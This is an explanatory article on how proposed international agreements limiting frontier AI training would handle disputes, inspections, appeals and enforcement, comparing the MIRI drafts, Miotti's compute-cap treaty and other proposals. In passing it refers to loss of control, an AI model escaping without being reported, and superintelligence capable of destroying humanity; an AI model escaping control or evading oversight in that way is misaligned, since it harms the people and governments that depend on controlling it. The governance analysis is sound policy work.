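# Dispute settlement, appeals and enforcement in proposed international agreements on frontier AI

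## What the proposed agreements would regulate, and what states could dispute

The proposed international treaties on frontier AI would have states limit or jointly supervise the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the training runs that produce them. Researchers and advocacy groups have published several drafts, but no binding agreement of this kind exists. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no upper limit on what developers may build.

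Any treaty needs a way to handle accusations that a party has broken it, which lawyers call dispute settlement. The process begins with a complaint and may continue through fact-finding, a decision, an appeal and enforcement. Settling disputes over frontier AI would be harder than usual, because the accused would often be a state powerful enough to ignore the outcome.

### What an agreement would limit

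The proposed agreements most commonly target computation. A developer trains a large model by adjusting billions of numerical parameters using text and other data. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, so a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A training threshold is a limit on that total. The European Union's AI Act already has one at 10²⁵ FLOP, with milder consequences. A model that crosses it is presumed to pose systemic risk and its developer takes on extra duties, but the model is not banned.

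The proposals also cover chips, because computation can't be seen from outside a building. Chips are physical objects, and only a few firms can make the best ones. Chip counts translate roughly into training capacity. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number formats common in training, and a well-run cluster might get 40 per cent of that in practice. Ten thousand of them would then perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day and pass the European figure in about a month, by which time an ordinary international tribunal would hardly have received the first written pleadings.

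Some proposals would also restrict certain research, especially work on achieving the same capability with less computation, because each such advance weakens a fixed threshold. This limit is the hardest to police because a new training method can begin as a few pages of mathematics and a small experiment on permitted hardware.

The proposals fall into four types. A halt would stop development beyond some level until the parties agree it is safe to continue. A conditional pause would stop development only if agreed warning signs appear. A framework convention would begin with general duties and institutions and leave the hard limits to later protocols, as the climate treaties did. A system of jurisdictional certification would have an international body judge whether each state's AI regulation meets a common standard.

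In all four families, states would have reasons both to cheat and to accuse others of cheating. Advanced AI could bring military and commercial advantage, and a state could use the same chips in the same data centre for permitted and forbidden work. A complaint, even an unfounded one, might bring foreign inspectors into a rival's data centre or slow its research for months. These motives remain when states cooperate. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, praised a new understanding with China on military AI and in the same interview called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese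 entities rent computing power.

### Four kinds of dispute

A dispute may concern a *fact*. For example, one state may claim that another is training a forbidden model in a hidden data centre, and the accused state may reply that the building houses a weather-forecasting service. Legal argument cannot settle this without evidence from the electricity supply, the chips and the logs of what ran on them. The accused state controls access to nearly all of that evidence.

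The parties may also agree on the facts but disagree about what the treaty means. For example, a state might train a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, stop, resume from the saved parameters with another 8 × 10²⁴, and claim that these were two training runs, each below a threshold of 10²⁵. Similar questions arise when a developer refines an existing model or trains a new one on the output of an old one. Inspectors cannot settle these questions, so the treaty needs somebody whose interpretation binds both sides and preferably applies to later cases too.

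A dispute over a *refused permission* is between a state and the treaty's own institutions. For example, a government might apply to train a large medical model above the threshold, and the licensing body might refuse after approving a similar project elsewhere. The government would want to know whether the body applied the same criteria to everyone. It would also want a quick answer, because a model can be out of date within months and a slow answer may be no more useful than a refusal.

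The last kind of dispute concerns an *excessive reaction*. For example, a state acting on intelligence reports disables another's data centre with a cyberattack, and the victim claims it was not breaking any rule. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies general international law, concluded in 2001 that a state injured by a breach may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. They must be proportionate to the injury and may not involve force. A state that takes countermeasures when there was no breach is responsible for its mistake. But these rules assume that somebody eventually decides whether there was a breach, which does not happen in many disputes.

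Real disputes would mix the four kinds. Suppose that satellite images reveal an unregistered cluster. Its owner admits that the cluster exists, but says that it only runs finished models for customers and that the licensing body has left its application undecided for a year. Meanwhile, the accuser cuts off chip supplies. A treaty with good inspectors but no one to interpret its terms would establish that the cluster exists and leave the parties to settle the other questions themselves.

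### Who could decide

The UN Charter requires states to seek a peaceful solution to serious disputes. Article 33 lists the usual means, from negotiation and inquiry to arbitration and judicial settlement, and leaves the choice to the parties. Four options matter most for an AI agreement.

Practically every treaty's dispute process starts with negotiation. The parties keep control of the result, can trade one grievance against another, and need not disclose secrets to outsiders. Negotiation is often enough to resolve a misunderstanding. If a state is knowingly cheating, however, negotiation mostly gives it more time, because nothing happens until both sides agree. This makes negotiation a *blocking point*, a step that cannot be completed unless a particular party agrees or cooperates.

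A political council consists of governments. One example is the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, which decides disputes between parties to the Chicago Convention of 1944. A council can act fast and can weigh consequences that a judge would have to ignore, such as the risk of war. However, its members vote as governments with allies and trade interests, and the outcome also depends on the voting rule. If the accused state can veto the decision, the council can only negotiate with it in front of the other members.

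In arbitration, the parties submit their case to a small tribunal set up for that dispute, and each side usually names one or more of the arbitrators. The parties can choose people who understand data centres and keep the proceedings confidential, which would matter greatly where the evidence consists of chip inventories and model code. But a reluctant party can decline to help create the tribunal. A standing court avoids this problem because its judges already hold office when the complaint arrives, and it can build up a consistent reading of the treaty over many cases. However, states have less say over who judges them, and the judges of a general court such as the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague are unlikely to know much about machine learning.

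Arbitration and courts both provide *adjudication*, a binding decision by a body that applies the agreement's rules. Whether a council does depends on the powers the treaty gives it. Many treaties combine the options in sequence, with a fixed period for talks before a party may go to a tribunal.

### Why a state can be judged only with its consent

A court can decide a dispute between states only with their consent, because no legislature stands above them to impose a court, as a national legislature can on people within its country. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the ICJ, applied this principle in 1923, when the Council of the League of Nations asked it for an opinion on a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia over Eastern Carelia. Russia was not a member of the League and refused to take part. The court declined to answer because doing so would have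 amounted to deciding the dispute without Russia's consent.

A state can consent in several ways. It may agree to submit a particular dispute after that dispute has arisen. It may join a treaty with a clause that sends future disputes under the treaty to a court or tribunal. Or it may make a general declaration accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction in disputes with other states that have done the same. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only the United Kingdom has such a declaration in force. Consent given in advance creates *compulsory jurisdiction*, which allows one party to bring a case without the other's agreement at the time. A government has some reason to want a fair procedure while it is negotiating a treaty, because it does not know whether it will later be accuser or accused, but it has very little reason once it has been accused.

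A state can accept a treaty's duties without accepting a court's jurisdiction over disputes about them. A clause in the 1948 Genocide Convention gives the ICJ jurisdiction, but the United States and China both joined with reservations against it. The American reservation requires the specific consent of the United States in each case. In 1999 Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members over that year's bombing campaign, relying partly on the convention. The United States pointed to its reservation, and within about five weeks the court removed the American case from its list without examining the air strikes.

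Refusing consent is the simplest way for a state to block a case, because it stops the case before it starts. A state that contests the evidence has to produce some of its own, and one that stalls a tribunal has to keep doing so, but a state that never consented only has to say so. It is still bound by the treaty, and other parties may still protest, publish their suspicions or retaliate. However, there would be no neutral finding on which side was right. In an AI agreement, this would affect third states most, because they would have to choose between two sets of secret intelligence.

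Defenders of the consent rule usually argue that powerful states would stay out of a treaty that exposed them to a judge they could not refuse, and that a treaty without those states would achieve little. This is a serious argument for letting states choose whether to join, but a weaker one for letting members choose afterwards which accusations they will answer.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

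The United States and China, the two states whose participation matters most, have so far agreed to talk. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), citing a briefing by China's commerce ministry, reports that they held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during the eighth round of their trade consultations. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they announced a standing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which match almost word for word, except that the American text uses "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". In both texts, the dialogue's purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits.

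Neither passage provides a procedure for deciding disputes. This matters little for a hotline when both governments use it, since they can warn each other of an accident without a judge, but it would matter if one failed to send a warning. Bessent wants either side to be able to send prompt alerts about serious incidents involving its models, but the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If one government learned months later that the other had kept silent about an escaped model, the two could argue indefinitely over whether the incident had been serious enough to report.

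The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent afterwards announced an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks contained this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they have yet to settle which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. The two governments could therefore dispute what the understanding means, and they would have no agreed text to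 interpret.

The next round of the dialogue was due by the end of November. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave the date as the 27th and placed the preparations within the trade consultations, with Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng leading. Neither government appears to have published a result by early December. In a trade forum, a complaint about a dangerous model would be negotiated alongside tariffs and chip licences, and either side could drop it in return for concessions.

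The dispute over chips suggests how China and the United States handle a grievance when nobody has authority to decide it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November export curbs if the two sides found no resolution, while Xi urged both sides to manage constructively the disagreements they could not resolve at once. Military contacts follow a similar pattern. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that working groups on encounters at sea and on crisis communication met in November, but that a memorandum on preventing accidents was progressing slowly.

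There is also little sign that Washington wants to go beyond talk. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. The Korea Times nonetheless lists the jurisdiction of international courts among the subjects of a joint statement by the American, Chinese and Russian presidents, along with nuclear risk reduction and United Nations reform. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce still unsettled.

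## The dispute clauses in the published drafts

The published drafts agree more on what to forbid than on who should decide whether a state has broken the rules. Three of them set the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP for training a model. One of these leaves every dispute to negotiation, another requires the United States and China to agree, and the third lets a council of fifteen governments decide by majority.

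### Clauses that oblige states only to talk

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would ban systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and require regulation of those above 10²¹. Article XII, on disputes, is a single sentence. It requires states that disagree about what the treaty means or how it applies to consult each other, with the aim of negotiating a settlement or agreeing on another of the peaceful methods in Article 33 of the UN Charter. The sentence closely follows one in the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The nuclear treaty also allows the meeting of its parties to offer help and recommend a time limit, but Article XII has no equivalent provision.

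Suppose the United States accuses China of training a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the limit. Under Article XII, the two governments must consult. If China denies the charge, the United States can propose an inquiry, an arbitration or a hearing at the ICJ, but each needs China's agreement. The article sets no deadline for the talks, so China could keep talking until the model was finished, without ever having to refuse.

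Other articles in Miotti's draft require parties to report anyone they suspect of developing highly dangerous systems to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto enforcement measures. Parties must also negotiate in good faith to create an international agency that would verify compliance, and to agree on a protocol for investigations by independent evaluators. But a state can negotiate in good faith and still reject every proposed text. Until the negotiations succeed, nobody can investigate a suspected data centre without the host government's permission.

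A clause this weak is at least easy to sign. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention has a similar one, and *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports 16 signatories. The convention directs parties to settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. They may use the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of the convention's member states, which can help them reach a friendly settlement but cannot impose one.

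However, the convention requires little of frontier AI developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls it the only binding international treaty on AI, but adds that eight jurisdictions in its sample negotiated or signed it without acquiring any obligation aimed at general-purpose models. Governments therefore accepted a weak dispute clause in a treaty that gives them few grounds to accuse each other of violations. That is poor evidence that the same clause would work in a treaty with a hard limit on training, where accusations would be far more serious.

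### Proposals that name somebody to decide

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) recommend a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a type of conditional pause, in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Existential Risk Observatory, the group behind the proposal, says in its announcement *New AI safety treaty paper out!* that the pause would begin when AI safety institutes determine that the risks of AI, including loss of control, have become unacceptable. Most of these institutes are government bodies that test advanced models.

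This arrangement would give a technical question to technical experts. But whether AI has become too dangerous is a separate question from whether a state has obeyed the pause. Testing a model can help assess the danger, but it cannot reveal a secret training run, because a state that is cheating will not hand over the model. The institutes also work for governments that may be parties to the dispute. If an American institute found the risk unacceptable and its Chinese counterpart did not, the parties would need a rule for choosing between the two findings.

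The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, proposed by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, comes closer to proposing a court. Under one of its proposed protocols, states might leave low-risk AI without international regulation, license higher-risk AI to common safety standards, confine very high-risk AI to a joint international laboratory and prohibit extreme-risk AI until sufficient safety measures exist. States would then dispute which tier a model belongs in, since a government would often want its own developers' models licensed and its rivals' models confined to the joint laboratory.

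The proposal suggests several bodies to run this system, including a council for political decisions, an agency to monitor implementation and "an adjudication mechanism to settle disputes". Keeping the adjudicator apart from the political council is sensible, because the council's members would be the governments most likely to accuse each other. But the mechanism's strength would depend on who appoints the judges and whether one state can start a case alone, which are left to the protocol's negotiators to decide. If both sides had to consent to each case, the accused state could block it as easily as under Miotti's clause.

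### The MIRI draft, from notice to finding

The most detailed procedure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) appeared in November 2025 and was also published in conference proceedings in July 2026. It sets out a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with commentary on most of them. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require prior approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

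Article III creates an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. The Council adopts the budget, approves challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of suspected sites) and appoints a Director-General to run the Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips, monitors training and coordinates inspections. The Council decides by *positive consensus*, meaning that a proposal passes only if no member objects. Each member can also veto the Technical Body's decisions.

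Any party to the treaty can start the dispute procedure in Article XI, which then runs as follows:

1. The complaining state notifies the accused state and shares its concern with the Director-General and the Council.
2. The accused state acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and provides clarification within five days.
3. If the issue remains unresolved, the complaining state may ask the Council to help adjudicate it, and may ask for a challenge inspection.
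4. The Council provides relevant information that it holds. It may also have the Technical Body compile documents, convene closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
5. The Council may determine that the accused state violated the agreement. Only then can it impose or recommend remedies under this article.

The article covers suspected cheating, unclear situations and the misuse of Protective Actions, the draft's term for measures, up to military force, that a party may take to stop the development of superintelligence. A state that lost a data centre to a foreign cyberattack could therefore use the same procedure as the state that accused it of cheating.

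Scher and colleagues adapted this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification. They shortened the period to five days because digital developments move quickly, and they suggest that even five may be too long. They hope the process will be fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before they take Protective Actions. But these deadlines apply only to the accused state. Article XI sets no deadline for the Council to discuss a complaint, approve an inspection or reach a finding. China, for example, could have to explain itself within five days of a notice, and the United States might then wait a year for the Council to act.

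Article II of the draft makes one part of the accuser's case easier by requiring the parties to assume that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. An accuser would have to prove that the training took place, but not what the developer intended.

Article XI leaves adjudication to the Council. The commentary on the article mentions that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows states to take a dispute to the ICJ if both agree, but the article itself provides no route to a court. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) states that the Council "may serve as a neutral arbitrator". The Council could be neutral in a dispute between two states that have no seat on it and are not close allies of a member, but not when one Council member accuses another.

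### The same accusation against China and against Brazil

In the earlier example, the United States has satellite images of an undeclared data centre in western China and believes it is being used to train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the MIRI procedure, the United States sends China a notice, and China replies on the fifth day that the building runs weather forecasts. The United States can go to the Council whether or not China answers, so China would gain nothing by staying silent and cannot block the case at the notice stage.

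The next stage depends on China's cooperation. If the United States requested a challenge inspection, China could block it by objecting. If China agreed, it would still have a say over the inspectors, because both the inspected state and the requesting state must approve the team. The treaty would then oblige China to open the site within 24 hours, but only China could let the inspectors in.

Even if the inspectors got in and found the training run, the Council would need consensus to declare a violation, so China could block the finding. If China accepted the finding, it could still object to every proposed remedy, such as giving up chips.

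China could also weaken the institutions before any complaint arose. The Director-General serves for four years and may serve a second term if the Council agrees. Article III does not provide for an acting head if the members cannot agree on a successor, or for carrying over the previous year's budget if they fail to adopt a new one. Only Council members pay assessed contributions. A government that expected an unfavourable technical report could let the post fall vacant or the money run out without mentioning the report.

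Now suppose the data centre is in Brazil, which has no seat on the Council, and the United States has the same evidence. Brazil gets the same five days to reply. It can reject the proposed inspectors and keep the site closed, but it has no vote on the inspection. It also can't prevent a finding, because Article XI does not require an inspection first. The United States and China could declare a violation based on satellite images and electricity records, and they could treat Brazil's refusal to admit inspectors as further evidence.

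The following table lists the consent needed at each step, including the physical opening of the site.

| Step | The United States accuses China | The United States accuses Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a challenge inspection | United States and China | United States and China |
| Approving the inspectors | United States and China | United States and Brazil |
| Opening the site | China | Brazil |
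| Finding a violation | United States and China | United States and China |
| Choosing a remedy | United States and China | United States and China |
| Appointing the Director-General | United States and China | United States and China |
| Adopting the budget | United States and China | United States and China |

If China is the accused state, it can block the process at all seven steps. Brazil, if accused, can do so at two, but neither lets it stop the finding. The United States would be in the same position as China if it were the accused Council member and China were the accuser.

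Brazil would also be in a weak position if it were the accuser. It could send China a notice and expect an answer within five days. After that, it would need both China and the United States to agree before it could obtain an inspection, a finding or a remedy.

Brazil's best protection would be an ally on the Council. If China wanted to shield Brazil from an American accusation, it could object to the inspection or the finding just as it could in its own case. Smaller states would therefore have a reason to align with China or the United States, and the treaty's findings would depend on alliances as well as evidence. Brazil would not be guaranteed a hearing either, because the Council may invite other states to join its deliberations but chooses which ones to invite.

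Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions but does not define "proactive", which leaves a little room for a different reading. The United States could argue that a finding is a reaction to a complaint and therefore needs no consensus. But it would then have to say which voting rule applies instead, and the article contains no other. Majority voting would make no difference while the Council has two members, because both would still have to agree.

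*Disqualification*, a rule that a party to a dispute may not vote on it, would not help either. If China could not vote, the United States alone would judge its own complaint. No voting rule can make a council of two impartial when one member accuses the other, so the Council would need more members or the treaty would need an outside judge.

The draft allows a partial improvement. The Council may delegate powers to the Technical Body, so the United States and China could agree in advance that the Technical Body's staff will make findings. Each government would keep its veto, and China could still cancel a finding against itself, but only after the staff had reached a conclusion. Under consensus, China can prevent any conclusion by asking for more documents or postponing the discussion.

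The difference matters if states care about their reputations. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses the MIRI draft's limit on training computation as a model and considers the case in which the parties cannot halt each other's AI development by technical means. In that case, Finke argues, great powers would face little material pressure to comply and would do so mainly to protect their standing. A formal finding would then help other governments decide whom to blame, even if nobody could enforce it. Openly vetoing a finding might also damage China's reputation. If the Council never reached a conclusion, other governments would have to judge from only an American accusation and a Chinese denial.

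### The earlier draft with an elected council

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the treaty, avoids most of these blocking points. It is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The drafters present it as an illustration and acknowledge that they are not well versed in international law. Its dispute article is nearly identical to the one in the MIRI draft, with the same 36-hour and five-day periods and the same list of remedies. The main difference is which institutions would apply the article.

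The book draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all parties, an Executive Council and a technical secretariat. Each party has one vote at the conference, which elects ten of the Council's fifteen members, adopts the budget and considers compliance matters that the Council reports to it. The other five Council seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Each Council member has one vote, and none has a veto. A majority of the Council can approve an inspection, find a violation or choose a remedy, but appointing or recalling the Director-General takes two-thirds.

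The American accusation against China would meet far fewer obstacles under this draft. China would have one of fifteen votes on the inspection, the finding and the remedy. It could still reject the inspectors and keep the site closed, because both drafts have the same rules on these two steps. The number of points at which China alone could block the process would fall from seven to two, and Brazil would have the same two.

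The draft does not specify whether a finding requires a majority of all Council members or only of those present. The United States would need eight votes in the first case, but six could be enough in the second, because the quorum is two-thirds of the Council, or ten members. In either case, six members could prevent a meeting by staying away, since only nine would be left. Six could also block the appointment of a Director-General. An accused member would therefore need five allies to do what China or the United States could do alone under the MIRI draft.

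The book draft removes the accused state's power to block a decision, but it doesn't disqualify that state from voting, so China could vote in its own case. One vote in fifteen would usually matter little, although it could decide a close case. A larger problem is that the other members would also vote as governments, so a majority could convict an unpopular state on weak evidence or acquit a powerful one despite strong evidence.

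The drafts differ in a similar way when a state complains of an excessive Protective Action. In both, the Council reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. The United States could object to any criticism of an American cyberattack under the MIRI draft, but could be outvoted under the book draft. The book draft also requires the Council to report its review to the conference, where the victim has a vote.

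### Appeals against a delayed or refused permission

The book draft also allows an appeal that the later draft does not. A government must report any planned training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to the agency before it starts. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved. The agency can extend the period any number of times by giving notice that it needs more time, but the government may appeal "excessive delays" to the Director-General or the Executive Council.

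This narrow right covers delay but not refusal, and the draft sets no deadline for deciding the appeal. The Director-General, who receives the appeal, also heads the organisation that caused the delay. The 30-day rule may be a more useful safeguard, because a lack of response favours the applicant. But 30 days is long for the smallest runs it covers. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100 chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations.

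Article IV of the MIRI draft no longer contains the 30-day rule or the appeal. Inspectors representing the United States and China must be present at the training facility, and both must approve the run in writing before it begins. Either may withhold approval or demand changes. The inspectors must check that the developer uses only training methods on an approved list, but Article IV does not limit them to refusing on that ground. It also sets no deadline, so an inspector can stop the run by doing nothing.

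The later MIRI draft also requires permission in more situations. Under the book draft, a state that wants to move AI chips must give 14 days' notice and let the agency observe the transfer. The MIRI draft requires the same notice, but the state must also wait for the Technical Body to approve the transfer. Article V provides no appeal if the Technical Body does not approve it.

Article XI is a possible substitute, since it covers any concern about how the parties implement the agreement. Suppose that a Brazilian hospital group wants to train a medical model with 3 × 10²³ FLOP and the Chinese inspector will not sign. Brazil could send China a notice and demand an explanation within five days. If the explanation was unconvincing, Brazil could go to the Council, where China could object to any decision against its own inspector. Brazil could instead ask the Technical Body to exempt the model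 as medical technology, but any Council member can veto an exemption. Brazil would therefore have no working appeal, because the state that refused permission could block either remedy.

Disputes about the treaty's meaning could go unresolved in the same way. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical limits prevent arguments over vague language. This is partly true, but governments could still disagree about how to apply a limit. The MIRI draft limits each run that further trains an existing model to 10²³ FLOP. A developer might put one model through ten such runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each, for a total of 9 × 10²³ FLOP. One government could count ten legal runs, and another could count a single run at nine times the limit. Article II has no rule for adding runs together. Because every run exceeds 10²² FLOP, the American and Chinese inspectors could stop the sequence by refusing to approve the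 next one. They would in effect settle the treaty's meaning case by case, without giving reasons that other developers could rely on.

### Why the MIRI draft has a two-member Council

Scher and colleagues favor starting with two members, mainly because of the power of the United States and China. Most frontier AI development takes place in these countries, so an agreement needs both, and Scher and colleagues believe that its institutions should reflect this. They expect the two governments to be able to attract or pressure nearly all other states into joining.

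The agreement is also meant to be quick to change, and two governments can approve a new threshold faster than a large conference can. Between Council decisions, the Director-General could make urgent changes to the thresholds for 30 days. The draft also lets Washington and Beijing check compliance through their own intelligence services, which they are expected to insist on, and requires them to give up as little autonomy as possible.

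The paper leaves the Council's eventual membership to negotiation, with the expectation that other powerful states may join. MIRI's summary is less definite, describing the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the United States and China.

These are good reasons for giving the two governments joint control over the rules. Neither would want the other to change a training threshold without its consent, and outsiders would have trouble enforcing a threshold that both rejected. But they are not good reasons for giving the two governments joint control over findings about one of them. A small council is fast when its members agree, and here they would be on opposite sides. The argument about power may explain why China would demand the ability to block a finding against itself, but it does not show that the resulting procedure would be reliable.

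Enlarging the Council would not solve the problem if the consensus rule remained. If each member independently had a 10 per cent chance of objecting to a finding, the chance that nobody objected would be 81 per cent with two members, 59 per cent with five and 21 per cent with fifteen. Real governments do not act independently, and an accused government is far more likely to object than this assumes. But under consensus, an additional member can still block a finding and cannot help outvote an objection.

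The founding members would also control any reform, because fundamental changes to the MIRI draft need consensus in the Council. The book draft instead has separate voting rules for amending the treaty and applying it. An amendment fails if any party rejects it, so a state cannot be bound by a new main text that it opposed. A finding that a state broke the existing text requires only a majority of the Council, so the state could not block it on its own.

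The table below compares the clauses.

| Draft | Who decides | Voting rule | Deadlines | Appeal | Where the accused state can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | The states in dispute | Both must agree | None | None | Any means of settlement beyond consultation |
| Council of Europe convention (adopted) | The states in dispute, with help from the Conference of the Parties | Both must agree | None | None | Any settlement |
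| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | An adjudication mechanism | For a protocol to settle | For a protocol to settle | For a protocol to settle | Depends on the protocol |
| MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues | Executive Council, initially the United States and China | Positive consensus | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to clarify, 24 hours to open a site; none for the Council | None | Council member: all seven steps. Other state: inspectors and site access |
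| Book draft, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Executive Council of fifteen states | Majority; two-thirds for the Director-General | Same as the MIRI draft | Only against excessive delay in approving a training run | Any state: inspectors and site access |

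## Bringing a case when the accused state refuses to take part

An independent tribunal would deny the accused state a vote on the outcome, but that state could still try to stop the case before it was heard. It could refuse consent, prolong the talks, decline to name an arbitrator, stay away from the hearing, or claim that national security puts the matter beyond review. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, or *UNCLOS*, has rules against the first four tactics. It is a useful model for an AI agreement because complainants have used those rules against China and Russia when those states refused to appear.

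### Consent given in advance

Four 1958 treaties on the law of the sea left disputes to a separate, optional protocol. Only 37 states joined it, and none ever used it, according to Petrig (2026) in *Law of the Sea Arbitration*. The negotiators of the 1982 convention therefore put the dispute procedure in the treaty itself. Each of the convention's 171 parties consented to the procedure by joining, and none may use a reservation to opt out of it entirely, the way the United States opted out of the court clause of the Genocide Convention.

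Under Article 286 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, if the parties cannot settle a dispute themselves, it goes to a court or tribunal "at the request of any party to the dispute", so one state's request is enough. Miotti's draft AI treaty requires both states to make the request.

The negotiators could not agree on a single court. Some governments wanted the ICJ, many developing countries preferred a new specialised tribunal, and the Soviet bloc favoured arbitration. Article 287 therefore lets each state choose among four procedures. If two states choose differently, their dispute goes to arbitration under Annex VII of the convention unless they agree otherwise, so that the mismatch does not block the case. A state that has chosen nothing "shall be deemed to have accepted arbitration in accordance with Annex VII". Only 55 states have filed a choice, and thirteen of the fifteen Annex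 VII arbitrations came about by default, Petrig reports. A default would suit an AI agreement too, because the United States and China would not have to agree on a court before signing.

An accused state may also argue that its consent does not cover the dispute. Under Article 288(4), the tribunal itself decides that objection. Otherwise the state could object and then deny that anyone had authority to rule on the objection. The state can still gain time by objecting, because a tribunal may suspend the main case while it considers its jurisdiction.

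### Talks with an end date

UNCLOS requires the parties to exchange views on how to settle a dispute before either starts a case, but it sets no time limit. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a permanent court in Hamburg that the convention created, ruled in 2001 that a state may stop exchanging views once it concludes that agreement cannot be reached. The complainant can then start a case, but the other side can still argue that it gave up too soon.

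The World Trade Organization (WTO) leaves less room for that argument. A member normally has ten days to answer a request for consultations. If the talks have not settled the dispute within 60 days of the request, the complainant may ask for a panel, the WTO's first-stage tribunal. In urgent cases, including those about perishable goods, it may do so after 20 days. Even that is longer than some training runs take. The cluster of ten thousand H100 chips described earlier could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks.

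The five-day deadline in Scher and colleagues' MIRI draft achieves little against a member of the Executive Council, because that member can veto whatever step comes next. The step after a deadline must be one the complainant can take alone.

### When a state will not name an arbitrator

A state can defeat a dispute clause by refusing to appoint its member of the panel, as happened under the peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. The treaties sent disputes to three-member commissions. Each side was to appoint one member, and the UN Secretary-General would choose the third if they could not agree. Western governments accused the three countries of violating the treaties' human rights provisions, and the three refused to appoint their members. In 1950 the ICJ advised that they were obliged to do so, but also that the Secretary-General could not appoint the third member while a party's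 own seat was empty. The commissions never sat. The Secretary-General was an *appointing authority*, an outside person or office that makes appointments when a party will not, but the treaties did not let him fill a party's own seat.

Annex VII covers every seat. IMOA, a Philippine maritime institute, reproduces the text, which sets out the following timetable, counted from the day the accused state receives the complaint:

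1. On day 0, the complaining state submits its claim and the grounds for it, and names the first of five arbitrators.
2. By day 30, the accused state must name the second. If it does not, the complainant has two weeks to ask the President of ITLOS to do so.
3. By day 60, the two states must agree on the other three arbitrators, who normally come from third countries, and on which of them will preside. If they fail, either state has two weeks to ask the President to fill the gaps.
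4. The President has 30 days from each request to make the appointments, in consultation with the parties. The names come from a list to which every party to the convention may nominate four people.

If the complainant makes its requests promptly, the tribunal should be complete by about day 90, even if the accused state never replies. A departing arbitrator is replaced in the same way, so a state cannot stop the case by persuading its own appointee to resign.

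If the President is a national of either side, the next senior eligible judge takes over. Under that rule, the Vice-President made the appointments in Ukraine's case against Russia over the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov. The President made appointments to nine other tribunals, according to Petrig, so ten of the fifteen needed someone other than the parties to fill seats. Not all of these gaps were attempts at obstruction, since states can disagree in good faith. But without an appointing authority, most of the fifteen cases would have lacked a complete tribunal.

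In an AI agreement, the authority should hold an office that the parties cannot leave vacant. The MIRI draft's Director-General would be a poor choice, since the United States and China must agree on the appointment. The President of the ICJ or the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration (an organisation in The Hague that administers disputes between states) would be safer, because both offices exist whether or not an AI agreement is working.

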